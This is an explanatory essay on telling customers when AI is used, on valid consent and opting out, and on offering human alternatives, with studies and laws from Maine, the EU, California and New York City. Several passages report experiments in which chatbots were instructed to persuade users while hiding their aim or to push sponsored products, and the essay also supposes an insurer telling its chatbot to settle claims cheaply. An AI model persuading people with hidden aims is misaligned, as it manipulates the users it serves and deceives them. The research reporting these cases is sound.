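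The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. The law took effect in September 2025, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *When It Comes to AI, Transparency Is Key* (2025). A shop that calls its chatbot Emma would probably need to give notice in Maine, but in Utah it could wait until a customer asks.

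These rules mainly cover conversations, but the customer has a larger interest in the system that judges her claim. Article 50(1) does not cover software that never converses with her. It also does not cover a reply that an employee drafts with AI, provided the employee properly reviews the text and sends it. Article 26(11) will require deployers to tell people about AI that makes or helps make decisions about them, but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. An insurer could therefore comply with Article 50 by disclosing its chatbot while the customer assumed that a person was calculating her payment.

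The Commission's guidelines allow a single message to serve both purposes, and the insurer should use one whether or not the law requires it. Before the customer types anything, the app could tell her: "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. A second AI system will decide your claim unless you ask for a member of staff." The insurer should repeat in the €1,500 offer that an AI system set the amount, since she may read the offer days later, in a different place.

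### What disclosure does to behaviour

Businesses have some reason to fear telling customers that they are talking to AI. In *Machines versus Humans*, a 2019 field experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself as one, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it did so before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

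The most recent comparable experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 truck drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform whose voice chatbot calls drivers to dispatch freight. Telling drivers that the caller was a chatbot reduced their response rate by about 11 per cent, while making the chatbot sound more human increased it.

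One experiment counted purchases and the other counted responses, so the results don't show that people minded chatbots less by the time of the second experiment. Drivers also have a good reason to answer a call about paid work, while someone who receives a sales call may lose little by declining. The insurance customer is probably more like the drivers, because she wants something from the conversation, but neither figure predicts how she would react.

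Some companies now routinely tell customers when they are talking to an AI. In the field trial reported in *Selling in the Wild* (2026), every AI sales agent identified itself as AI in its greeting and again on request. The trial therefore cannot measure how disclosure affects sales, but its audit is worth copying. Reviewers who did not know which agent was involved read 2,000 conversations from each of two AI agents, 1,000 from human staff, and every conversation that had led to a complaint. They looked for faults such as an agent failing to say it was AI, or to hand over to a person, when a visitor asked.

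People who know that they are talking to a machine can still be swayed by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone used the same chatbot, but one group saw no label, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group with no label, 13.1 in the group with only the label, and 6.3 in the group that also saw the instructions.

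The label probably failed because participants already knew without it that they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of each group knew this, and nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. But participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could move on, so the experiment cannot show how many would have stopped talking to a chatbot that disclosed its identity or its aim.

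Warnings were less effective in a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). One group of shoppers read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. After the researchers explained the manipulation in full, this group's sales rate fell by 5 percentage points, almost exactly as much as in groups that had seen no warning. Shoppers had apparently learned little they could use from the label. Disclosure may have worked better for the British participants because they had read the chatbot's instructions.

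An insurer's notice that a customer is chatting with AI gives her what she needs to opt out and ask for a person. It does not protect her if the insurer has instructed the chatbot to close claims cheaply. Telling her about those instructions would help, though the insurer should delete any it would be ashamed to show her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that a disclosure of purpose is only as honest as the deployer who writes it, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

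### Whether disclosure keeps people from help

Some critics object that disclosure scares people away from services that would benefit them. In KIOS's *Want to opt out of AI?*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry support, imagines an electrician who uses AI to answer customers' questions about when he is free. Castro says that having to disclose this might put customers off.

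The sales-call experiment seems to support him, because the undisclosed chatbot performed as well as a proficient human. But a lost sale hurts the seller, and purchase rates cannot show whether customers were worse off without the product.

The objection is more serious when the person needs the service. Suppose 1,000 customers would file claims through the insurer's chatbot at night, and disclosure leads 110 of them to close the app (illustrative figures, using the 11 per cent from the truck drivers). They lose a few hours if a telephone line opens at eight in the morning, but some may never claim if the insurer has no telephone line, and that harm comes largely from the lack of an alternative. Concealing the AI would get those claims filed, but only by withholding from 110 people a fact that would have changed their decision.

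The insurer can correct mistaken fears about the AI's accuracy by putting its test results next to the notice, but some customers will still refuse. A deployer that hides the AI to prevent these refusals gets the customers' business without their consent.

### The conditions of valid consent

A deployer does not need consent for everything. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that European data protection law treats consent as one of several legal bases for using personal data. An insurer may therefore be entitled to process a claim without the customer's consent. But if the insurer relies on consent, for instance to train a model on the customer's photographs, that consent has to be valid.

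Most of the conditions for valid consent are already established in medicine. *The ménage à trois of healthcare* (Saccà, Turrini et al., 2024) requires consent to be specific to the patient's case, free, fully informed, easy to understand and open to withdrawal at any time. In bioethics, the person must also have the capacity to decide. The GDPR has similar requirements for personal data, and also requires a clear affirmative act and separate consent for each purpose.

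Of the conditions for valid consent, deployers most often treat information as a formality. Kane (2026) notes in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that most internet users do not read long terms and conditions. A sentence buried in them therefore informs almost nobody. A short notice can also fail if it states only that the company uses AI. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls for an account of where AI enters a patient's care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control. The insurance customer likewise needs to know whether the system sorts her photographs or sets her payment.

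The insurance customer also has to understand what she is told, but she does not need to know how the AI works. Patients validly consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, because they know that it will make them unconscious and roughly how risky it is. Similarly, the customer needs to know that a machine will set her payment, how often it gets payments wrong, and what she can do about a mistake. The insurer can check her understanding by asking her, before she agrees, who will decide her claim. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that people can give informed consent to AI, since most cannot follow how a neural network works and even its developers cannot fully explain its outputs. However, this opacity is an obstacle to consent only when nobody can tell the customer the likely consequences.

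Consent is voluntary only if she can say no without losing something she is entitled to. When terms are bundled so that one button accepts the claims system, the reuse of her photographs and the chatbot's marketing messages, she has to accept all three to get her kitchen repaired. Companies that switch features on by default don't ask for consent at all. KIOS describes Kara Quinn, a teacher in Washington State who was changing her email address because her provider had begun to use AI to summarise her incoming mail. "Who decided that I don't get to read what another human being wrote?" she asked. She could leave, but she needed a new address to do it. A provider may have good reasons to switch on a harmless feature for everybody, but it cannot then treat users' silence as consent.

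Capacity to consent varies with the person and the moment. Unconscious or delirious patients cannot consent, and children may be able to consent only in part. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* gives the example of adolescents who are comfortable with AI while their parents are not, which leaves open who should decide. A customer whose kitchen floods at two in the morning still has capacity, but her insurer would do better to wait until the emergency is over to ask about long-term uses of her data.

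It is hard to limit consent to a specific scope because developers keep finding new uses for data. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine an actor who lets a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks. A model trained on them could later produce political endorsements or hate speech in his voice. AI can also infer things that a person never disclosed. Pistilli and Trevelin cite the American retailer Target, which worked out from purchases such as unscented products and vitamins that a teenager was pregnant, and sent her advertisements for baby products before her father knew. Someone who agrees to let a shop record her purchases would hardly expect that. A deployer can keep to the agreed scope by naming the use and asking again before using the data for anything else. A phrase like "to improve our services" sets no limits, so it gives the customer nothing definite to agree to.

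Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet once a model has learnt from someone's data. The insurer can delete the customer's photographs from its files, but their influence on the model remains, and removing it may require retraining the model. One technique, called SISA, divides the training data into separate parts so that developers can remove data more selectively. Pistilli and Trevelin consider it promising but computationally demanding at scale, and it cannot recall material a system has already generated and distributed. Before the customer agrees, the insurer should tell her which parts of her consent she can take back. If it cannot remove her data from a model, she may still reasonably agree, but she should know that the choice is permanent.

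The insurer should ask her separately whether AI may judge this claim, whether the company may keep her photographs for training, and whether the assistant may accept offers in her name up to a limit. No answer should be preselected, and refusing to let the company keep her photographs should not slow down the claim.

### The autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which consenting reduces a person's later ability to choose. Someone who lets companies use her data exercises her autonomy, but the resulting systems may build a profile that shapes how other people see her. They may predict that she is a poor risk, so lenders, landlords or employers offer her less. They may also imitate her voice or writing and attribute to her things she would never have said.

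Consent can be valid even when it narrows later choices, as most important agreements do. Someone who sells a house can no longer live in it, and a patient who agrees to sterilisation may never have children. These agreements are valid because the person knew what they were giving up. John Stuart Mill held that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, since that gives up the very freedom the agreement is supposed to express, but sharing data with an insurer gives up far less.

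Two versions of the insurance case show what makes consent invalid. In the first, the insurer asks whether it may use the customer's claim history to set her next premium, warns her that the premium could rise by, say, 20 per cent, and pays the claim whatever she answers. She agrees and the premium rises. She has less money to spend on other things, but her consent was valid. In the second, she ticks a box about "improving our services", and the insurer uses her claim history to raise her premium. Her consent does not cover this use because nobody told her about it. The higher premium is not a further reason to call her consent invalid.

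Consent may not be enough to protect people. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of a lending algorithm. The lender needs a customer's own financial history to score her, so withholding it makes a difference, though she may be denied the loan. But the lender does not need her history to train the model. If a million other people have shared theirs, the model will rate people like her in much the same way whether or not she shares hers. She therefore needs rules about what lenders may predict and how they may use the predictions. By contrast, refusing to supply recordings of her voice gives her real protection against imitation, because a convincing copy requires them.

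### Bystanders

Individual consent cannot protect bystanders. A passenger who books a self-driving car can read a notice in the app and order a taxi with a driver instead. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car has made no such choice, and the operator does not know who she is. Even if the operator painted "self-driving" on the doors, she could act on that information only by staying off public roads.

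Asking everyone in advance would not solve the problem. Suppose the operator surveys 10,000 residents along a route and 9,999 agree. The car cannot drive down the street without affecting the one who refused. Either her refusal keeps the cars away, which gives each resident a veto over what all the others may use, or the cars come anyway and her refusal has no effect. The customer's downstairs neighbour is in the same position on a smaller scale, since he could not refuse the insurer's claims system for himself without also refusing it for the customer.

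Pedestrians have never consented to human drivers or self-driving cars. Governments protect them from human drivers with driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance, so the lack of consent is no special objection to self-driving cars. But because pedestrians have not consented, somebody has to set limits on their behalf and answer to them for the result. Public hearings and elections give residents a collective say, although those who lose the vote still have not consented. According to Kane, rideshare drivers in California have organised against self-driving cars and called for more regulation, partly because they fear losing their jobs, a loss that passengers cannot consent to on their behalf.

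Telling bystanders about an AI system can be worthwhile even if they have not consented to it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. A shopper who sees such a notice can complain to the shop or a regulator, but going in because she needs bread does not mean she agrees to have a camera analyse her face.

### A patient who refuses language models

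Suppose a patient with a complicated illness tells her doctor that she wants no large language model in her care. The hospital (an invented one) uses such models in three ways: to suggest diagnoses, to search medical guidelines and to sort messages in its records system. Temsah and colleagues propose six steps for this conversation, and here they might go as follows:

1. The doctor asks what the patient understands by a language model and what worries her about it. She does not want a technology company to have her records.
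2. The doctor tells her about all three uses and whether each one sends identifiable information outside the hospital. Only the diagnosis tool does.
3. The doctor works out which uses the hospital can avoid safely and without a disproportionate demand on its resources. She can make the diagnosis and search the guidelines without a model, but the message system runs for every patient and the hospital cannot switch it off for one.
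4. The doctor explains the alternatives and their drawbacks. Without the diagnosis tool, reviewing the patient's long file will take more time, and the doctor will not have an automated summary to work from.
5. The doctor records the conversation, the patient's reasons, what they agreed to leave out and what the hospital could not change.
6. The hospital respects the patient's preference where it can, without assuming that she has a right to an entirely separate form of care.

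The right solution depends on why the patient objects. This patient may accept the message system, and even the guideline search, because neither sends her records outside the hospital. If she had objected that nobody had tested the diagnosis tool on people like her, moving it onto the hospital's own computers would not have helped.

Temsah and colleagues do not require a hospital to maintain separate AI-free staff and systems. They also say that refusal should not lead to coercion, disadvantage or a reduction in otherwise appropriate care. These positions are in tension, since a slower review without AI is itself a disadvantage. It seems fair to distinguish the drawbacks of doing without the tool from any the hospital adds. A longer appointment follows from the patient's choice, but moving her to the back of the waiting list would punish her for refusing.

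The hospital also has an interest in finding that an accommodation would cost too much. The written record lets an outside reviewer check, for example, whether the hospital told one patient that it could not switch off a tool and then switched it off for another. Doctors should not put identifiable records into a publicly available chatbot that the hospital has not approved, even if the patient has no objection.

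An emergency may leave no time to tell a patient about AI and get her consent. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* accepts that lengthy disclosure could delay urgent treatment and calls for exceptions that depend on the risk, but denies that safety automatically overrides autonomy. If the patient arrives unconscious a month later, her doctors can consult the record of her earlier refusal. It shows that she objected to outside companies, so they could use a tool that runs inside the hospital without going against her stated reason.

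Refusals may also affect other patients. Saccà and colleagues warn that if many members of one group refuse AI, the group will be missing from the data that later systems learn from. For example, if a group makes up 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and half of them refuse and nobody else does, its share of the data falls from 10 per cent to about 5. This is a good reason to invite volunteers from the group to help test the system, but not to override anyone's refusal, especially since members may distrust the system because its developers had too little data about them.

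### Consent to AI note-taking

Many patients may first face the question of consent to AI with routine software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* observes that such systems raise questions of awareness, consent and trust before patients can ask them. The doctor needs to ask the patient before switching the software on, because if it is already running when she sits down, it may record her symptoms before she learns that it is there.

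A patient who agrees to let software draft the notes of her visit has not agreed to every use of the recording. She may not want the software's supplier to keep the audio or train a model on it. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that users of voice assistants agreed to recordings to improve the service, and discovered years later that human contractors had been listening, sometimes to intimate conversations the devices had recorded by accident. A doctor who asks for consent should be able to say who will hear the recording and when the supplier will delete it.

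Refusal is usually easy to accommodate here, because the doctor can type the notes instead. Typing may take longer, and if the doctor looks at the screen more, the patient gets less of the attention she came for. She should hear this before she decides, in a tone that doesn't push her to agree.

The patient cannot consent for everyone in the room. If her daughter comes along and mentions her own depression, the software records that too. The daughter is a bystander, but unlike the pedestrian, she is sitting in front of the doctor, who controls the system and can ask them both and leave it off if either objects. Temsah and colleagues say researchers still need to study how many patients would object to a language model in their care, and why.

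## How many people choose a human when they can

An insurer that lets customers talk to a person must estimate how many will ask to. It could count the people who want the option to exist, those who say they would choose a human, or those who choose one when they can. These numbers can differ widely without anyone being inconsistent. A customer might want her insurer to keep its phone line, tell a pollster that she prefers talking to people, and still type her question to the chatbot because she wants an answer before she goes to bed.

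### What people tell surveys

Most Americans feel that they can do little or nothing to control the use of AI in their own lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*. A news summary, *Pew research: Americans want AI out of their personal lives*, puts the share at 57 per cent and reports that 61 per cent want more control. The second figure is Pew's closest to a measure of demand for a choice, but it doesn't show how many people want a human alternative, since some might be content with turning off AI summaries in their email.

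People also use technology that worries them, so the share who are concerned about AI does not show how many of an insurer's customers will ask for a person. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49 per cent had used an AI chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024, but 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society and only 16 per cent a positive one. In another Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021.

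Laws and regulation would make 72 per cent of 3,513 UK residents more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). That is up from 62 per cent in the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). The research organisation NatCen ran the newer survey in November 2024 with a probability-based panel, which represents the public better than a panel of volunteers.

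But someone who wants a regulator to check the insurer's AI may not want to judge it herself. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found many such people among 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants said which imaginary AI products they preferred, and the products differed in how far they respected 11 ethical principles, including freedom and autonomy. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall. The largest group, 47 per cent, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, and Carroll and colleagues describe them as deferring to regulatory oversight.

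Older studies of patients asked more directly about humans and machines. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, surveyed 229 patients awaiting scans in Cologne in 2020. On a five-point scale, patients rated AI diagnosis at 3.90 if a doctor supervised it and 1.64 if nobody did. When asked whose diagnosis should prevail if the two disagreed, 67 per cent of all patients chose the doctor, 3 per cent chose the AI, about a quarter were undecided, and the rest gave no answer. Among those who took a side, 96 per cent chose the doctor, but an estimate of demand has to include the undecided, because they too will end up with one or the other.

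Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) held 15 focus groups with 87 American patients in 2019 and 2020 for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*. Participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI if they felt strongly about it. None of them reported any experience of AI in their own care, so their preferences were hypothetical.

People now have more experience with AI. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 75 per cent of the 1,919 job seekers said that AI had already evaluated them. Medicine may also be less of a special case than the early studies suggest. The Next Web (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, though only 17 per cent expected a positive effect on the country as a whole.

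Companies with something to sell also publish surveys. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill on access to human customer service, quotes a Forbes column by Ori Faran about his own company's survey of 594 consumers. The survey found that 81 per cent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Of these, according to the column, 12 per cent would wait more than five minutes and 16 per cent would wait 11 minutes or more. The two figures cannot both be right, because anyone willing to wait 11 minutes is also willing to wait more than five. If the 12 per cent were people who would wait six to ten minutes, only about 23 per cent of all respondents would wait more than five.

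The committee's analysis does not state what Faran's company sells or how it found its respondents. An insurer should know both before it relies on the 81 per cent. The analysis also cites a Data for Progress finding that 70 per cent of Americans are frustrated by automated telephone systems, but this does not show how many would refuse a good chatbot.

### What job applicants chose

The strongest evidence of what people do comes from job interviews in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 of them eligible. A random draw sent 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396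 choose between the two.

Anna followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. At the start of each call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the hiring decision. Applicants also took a test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision.

When applicants had a choice, 78 per cent of those who made one chose the AI. The share was 82 per cent among people who applied remotely and 69 per cent among those who walked into a recruitment centre. A total of 2,824 people asked for a human, about 21 per cent of everyone who had the choice.

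Jabarian and Henkel measured the effect on hiring by comparing the two groups that had no choice:

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more offers, 18 per cent more job starts and 17 per cent more people still employed after a month than human interviews did. Of the PSG recruiters surveyed, 61 per cent had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. One likely explanation for the better results is that the AI covered more of the interview guide, averaging 6.8 topics per interview compared with 5.5 for humans. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

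Applicants in the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the company, although they found the AI less natural to talk to. The applicant refused to continue talking to a machine in 5 per cent of the AI interviews, and the system failed in another 7 per cent.

PSG supplied the data for *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) but had no part in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's Chief AI Economist after the study ended. The researchers had set out their design and questions in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

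The applicants could choose whether a human or an AI interviewed them, but a human made the hiring decision either way. The insurance customer would be in the same position if she could report her burst pipe to a chatbot or an employee, with a human handler setting the payment in both cases. The 21 per cent therefore does not show how many people would ask for a human if the AI made the decision, and that share could well be higher. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejections.

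### Why answers and choices differ

People who state a preference in a survey rarely have to wait for the option they choose. Jabarian and Henkel suspect that many applicants chose the AI because it could interview them at any time, including immediately. Remote applicants who went on to start a job had waited an average of 0.56 days for an AI interview and 1.93 days for a human one. But recruiters took longer to decide after an AI interview. The median time to an offer was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview. Applicants could easily see that the AI was available sooner, but they were unlikely to know about the later delay. A deployer that wants people to make an informed choice should tell them how soon each option starts and how long it takes to reach a decision.

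Defaults matter too. If applicants did not choose by a deadline, Anna, the AI interviewer, called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. The company did this because most applicants had never dealt with such an agent. They could still ask for a human, but the AI had a chance to persuade them first. At the recruitment centres, where human recruiters asked the question, the share choosing the AI was 12 points lower. Who asked may not explain the whole gap, because people who walk into a centre may differ from those who apply remotely, and their human interview would have been face to face.

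The stakes affect how people answer surveys, and probably how they choose. Patients in Cologne accepted AI less readily for more serious diseases, with average ratings of 3.77 for mild conditions and 2.97 for severe ones. Yet most job applicants chose the AI, even though a job matters a great deal to them. They may have been reassured that a human would make the hiring decision.

A survey also leaves respondents to imagine the AI, and some will think of the worst chatbot they have used. Among applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 per cent still chose it for the interview, compared with 77 per cent of those who expected a good effect. These figures cover only the 14 per cent of invited applicants who completed a follow-up survey, but they suggest that people's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they will talk to a particular system when offered the choice.

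Some people may choose a machine because they fear how a human will judge them, as some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot seem to have done. In the interview experiment, 6.0 per cent of survey respondents with a human interviewer felt the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.3 per cent of those with the AI, though these percentages represent only 22 and 62 people. The fear has some basis. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that they did not find in the AI's.

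Applicants who chose the AI also had lower average test scores than those who chose a human, with 3.14 versus 3.37 out of 6 in language and 47.5 versus 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. Perhaps weaker applicants expected the AI to be more forgiving. An insurance customer who had ignored a dripping pipe for a month might also find it easier to admit this to a chatbot.

These differences mean that a choice can reveal something about the person who makes it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model of this problem by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the same experiment. Applicants gain from having the choice if employers ignore which interviewer they chose. But if employers take it into account, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even when applicants know that employers are drawing conclusions from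 their choice. An insurer could do similar harm if its handlers saw that a customer had asked for a person and assumed she was a troublemaker.

### What deciding is worth

People may also value the power to decide for its own sake. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). In their experiment, one player could keep control of a decision that affected both players' earnings or hand it to the other. They identified the terms on which each player in charge was indifferent between keeping control and handing it over. On those terms, each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes.

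The players later put a value on the same gambles with no decision attached. If they had cared only about money, the gamble from keeping control and the gamble from handing it over should have been worth the same to them. The large majority instead valued the second gamble more highly, so they had been willing to give up some expected money to keep the decision.

The result applies most directly to the customer's power to accept or reject a settlement. It applies less directly to an opt-out from the claims system, because she does not decide her own claim even if she opts out. But choosing between a handler and the AI is itself a decision, and she may value having that choice even if she ends up with the AI.

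Choosing whom to delegate to also involves judging who is more competent. The Cologne patients trusted doctors more than AI to make a diagnosis and to calm their fears, but they trusted AI more to plan treatment according to the latest science. A person who values control may therefore still prefer to give some tasks to AI.

### A small trial

Neither the surveys nor the interview experiment can give the insurer its own figure. It can get one by offering the choice to 1,000 successive customers (all figures in this trial are illustrative) and proceeding as follows:

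1. Include every customer with a new claim, whether she uses the app, telephones or posts a form.
2. Ask separately whether she wants a person to answer her questions and whether she wants a person to decide her claim. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* makes a similar separation by comparing AI that decides alone with AI that advises or screens for a human.
3. Preselect neither answer, and give the honest waiting time and the tested error rate for each route.
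4. Vary one feature of the offer at random, such as which option comes first, but let everyone reach a person.
5. Record how many customers saw the offer, answered it, chose a person, reached that person and gave up while waiting.
6. Hide each customer's choice from whoever decides her claim, as far as the process allows. In the interview experiment, recruiters dealing with remote applicants could not see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer.
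7. Ask a random sample afterwards whether they want the insurer to keep the option, including people who chose the AI.

The insurer should write down in advance which figure it will use. If 120 of the 1,000 customers choose a person to decide, the estimate is 12 per cent. For a share *p* of *n* customers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 2 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 10 and 14 per cent. With only 100 customers, the margin would be more than 6 points. Comparing two versions of the offer requires more customers. Even with 500 in each group, the insurer could not reliably distinguish a take-up of 12 per cent from one of 16.

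Customers who don't answer can distort the result more than chance does. Suppose only 600 of the 1,000 answer and 90 of them choose a person. That is 15 per cent of those who answered but only 9 per cent of everyone who received the offer. If all 400 who didn't answer would have chosen a person, the share would be 49 per cent. The insurer should not assume that these 400 are content with the AI, and it can narrow the range by telephoning a random sample of them.

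A trial in a quiet month also won't show what happens after a flood, when claims are larger and customers more anxious. The insurer should repeat the trial at a busier time before using the result to plan staffing. The share may also change as customers get used to the AI, although it stayed fairly stable over three months in the interview experiment.

### When few people choose a person

If the trial found that only 3 per cent of customers want a person to decide, an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would still have 3,000 customers asking for one. The insurer should check whether theirs are the unusual claims on which its AI does worst before concluding that the option does little good.

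Low take-up can also reflect a poor offer. Customers may not have noticed it, or may have given up when they saw a three-day wait, so the insurer should check how many saw the offer and how many left the queue. If take-up doubles when the wait falls to ten minutes, the long wait was part of the reason take-up was originally only 3 per cent.

People can benefit from an option they do not use. Richardson and colleagues' participants said that keeping a choice was important to their comfort with AI in their care. A customer may use a chatbot calmly at midnight because she knows she can call in the morning. In Ao and Wu's model of refusal, the possibility that people will walk away can restrain the other side even if nobody does.

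The insurer may still scale back an expensive service if few customers use it. For example, it could let them book a call instead of staffing a line all night. It could drop the choice for a trivial task if hardly anyone uses it and most customers say they would not miss it. But if 3 per cent choose a person and 70 per cent want the option to remain, the insurer can use the 3 per cent figure to decide how much of the service to provide, but not to justify abolishing it.

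## Providing a human alternative

Once an insurer knows roughly how many customers will ask for a person, it has to decide what to offer them. Some human alternatives hardly help. The customer with the burst pipe is no better off if she has to hunt for the right button and wait 40 minutes, only to hear an employee read out the chatbot's last message.

The insurer can make mistakes in where it places the option to leave the automated system, who answers and what authority they have, whether they receive the case history, how long the customer must wait, and what she must give up for requesting a human. California has begun to regulate some of these choices and has left others to the business.

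### California's Right to Human Customer Service Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act (AB 1609) on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, for customers whose account address is in California. It applies to these businesses whether or not they use a chatbot, including those that use only a telephone menu.

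During business hours, a covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it offers customer service. It must then make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give her an appointment within one business day. Once she reaches an agent, the business must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time or more than an hour in total. The 15-minute limit does not cover requests by email, web form or voicemail.

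A business that misses these limits has not necessarily broken the law. Its effort counts as good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed and intended to achieve compliance. An insurer that hires enough agents to meet a reasonable forecast of demand would probably be safe if demand unexpectedly exceeded it one day, but an insurer that never had enough agents would have a weak defence. The Act also excuses failures caused by emergencies, such as power cuts and computer outages.

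Only public prosecutors can enforce the Act, although the National Law Review warns retailers that customers may still try to use a violation as the basis for a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a business at the revenue threshold, $5,000 is 0.001 per cent of a year's revenue. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on what counts as one violation, which the Act does not define. If every missed request counted separately, 1,000 of them could cost almost $10 million. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter of objection from a coalition that included several insurers' associations, asked legislators to rule out penalties per customer or per call, but the final text does not do so.

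The exemptions fit poorly with the idea that people most need a choice when the stakes are high and the service is hard to avoid. Credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are hospitals for almost everything connected with care, including appointments and bills. The Act also leaves out services with a free option. It lets a customer with a faulty kettle ask a large retailer for a person, but doesn't give a patient with a confusing hospital bill the same right. Other laws regulate hospitals and credit agencies, which may explain their exemptions, but a patient calling about a bill may still be unable to reach a person.

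### Placing the exit

A draft from June 2026 required a "simple, clear, and conspicuous" way to ask for a person, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final text requires only a simple way, which can include commonly understood commands, menu selections or spoken requests. A chat window with no visible button would seem to comply as long as it responds when somebody types "agent". A customer who has never used a chatbot, or who writes little English, may not know to type this and may never discover that a person was available.

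New York City has proposed a stricter rule. Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) reports that Samuel Levine, the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, announced it on 20 October 2026 and accused companies of using technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds. Customers would be able to reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, giving a voice command or choosing a menu option. They would not have to go through further automated stages or give a reason, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida* (2026). If nobody was free or the queue was unreasonably long, the business would have to tell them how else to get help, such as by leaving a message that it must answer by a stated time.

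Under New York City's proposed rules, a business whose automated customer service gave customers no way to reach a human would be presumed to have acted deceptively unless it could show otherwise, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation. The rule was still a proposal on 26 November 2026, the date of WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). Lawyers' summaries give different dates for the public hearing, with 19 November in the National Law Review and 18 December in Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

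Businesses would prefer that customers try a chatbot first. The California Chamber of Commerce asked that the duty to provide a human begin only when a chatbot could not deal with the customer's concerns. This makes some sense, since a chatbot can tell a customer her policy number faster than any employee. But someone would have to decide whether the chatbot had failed, and the business would have an interest in the answer. Steven Fulop, who heads a New York business organisation, objected to the city's proposal by asking how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem.

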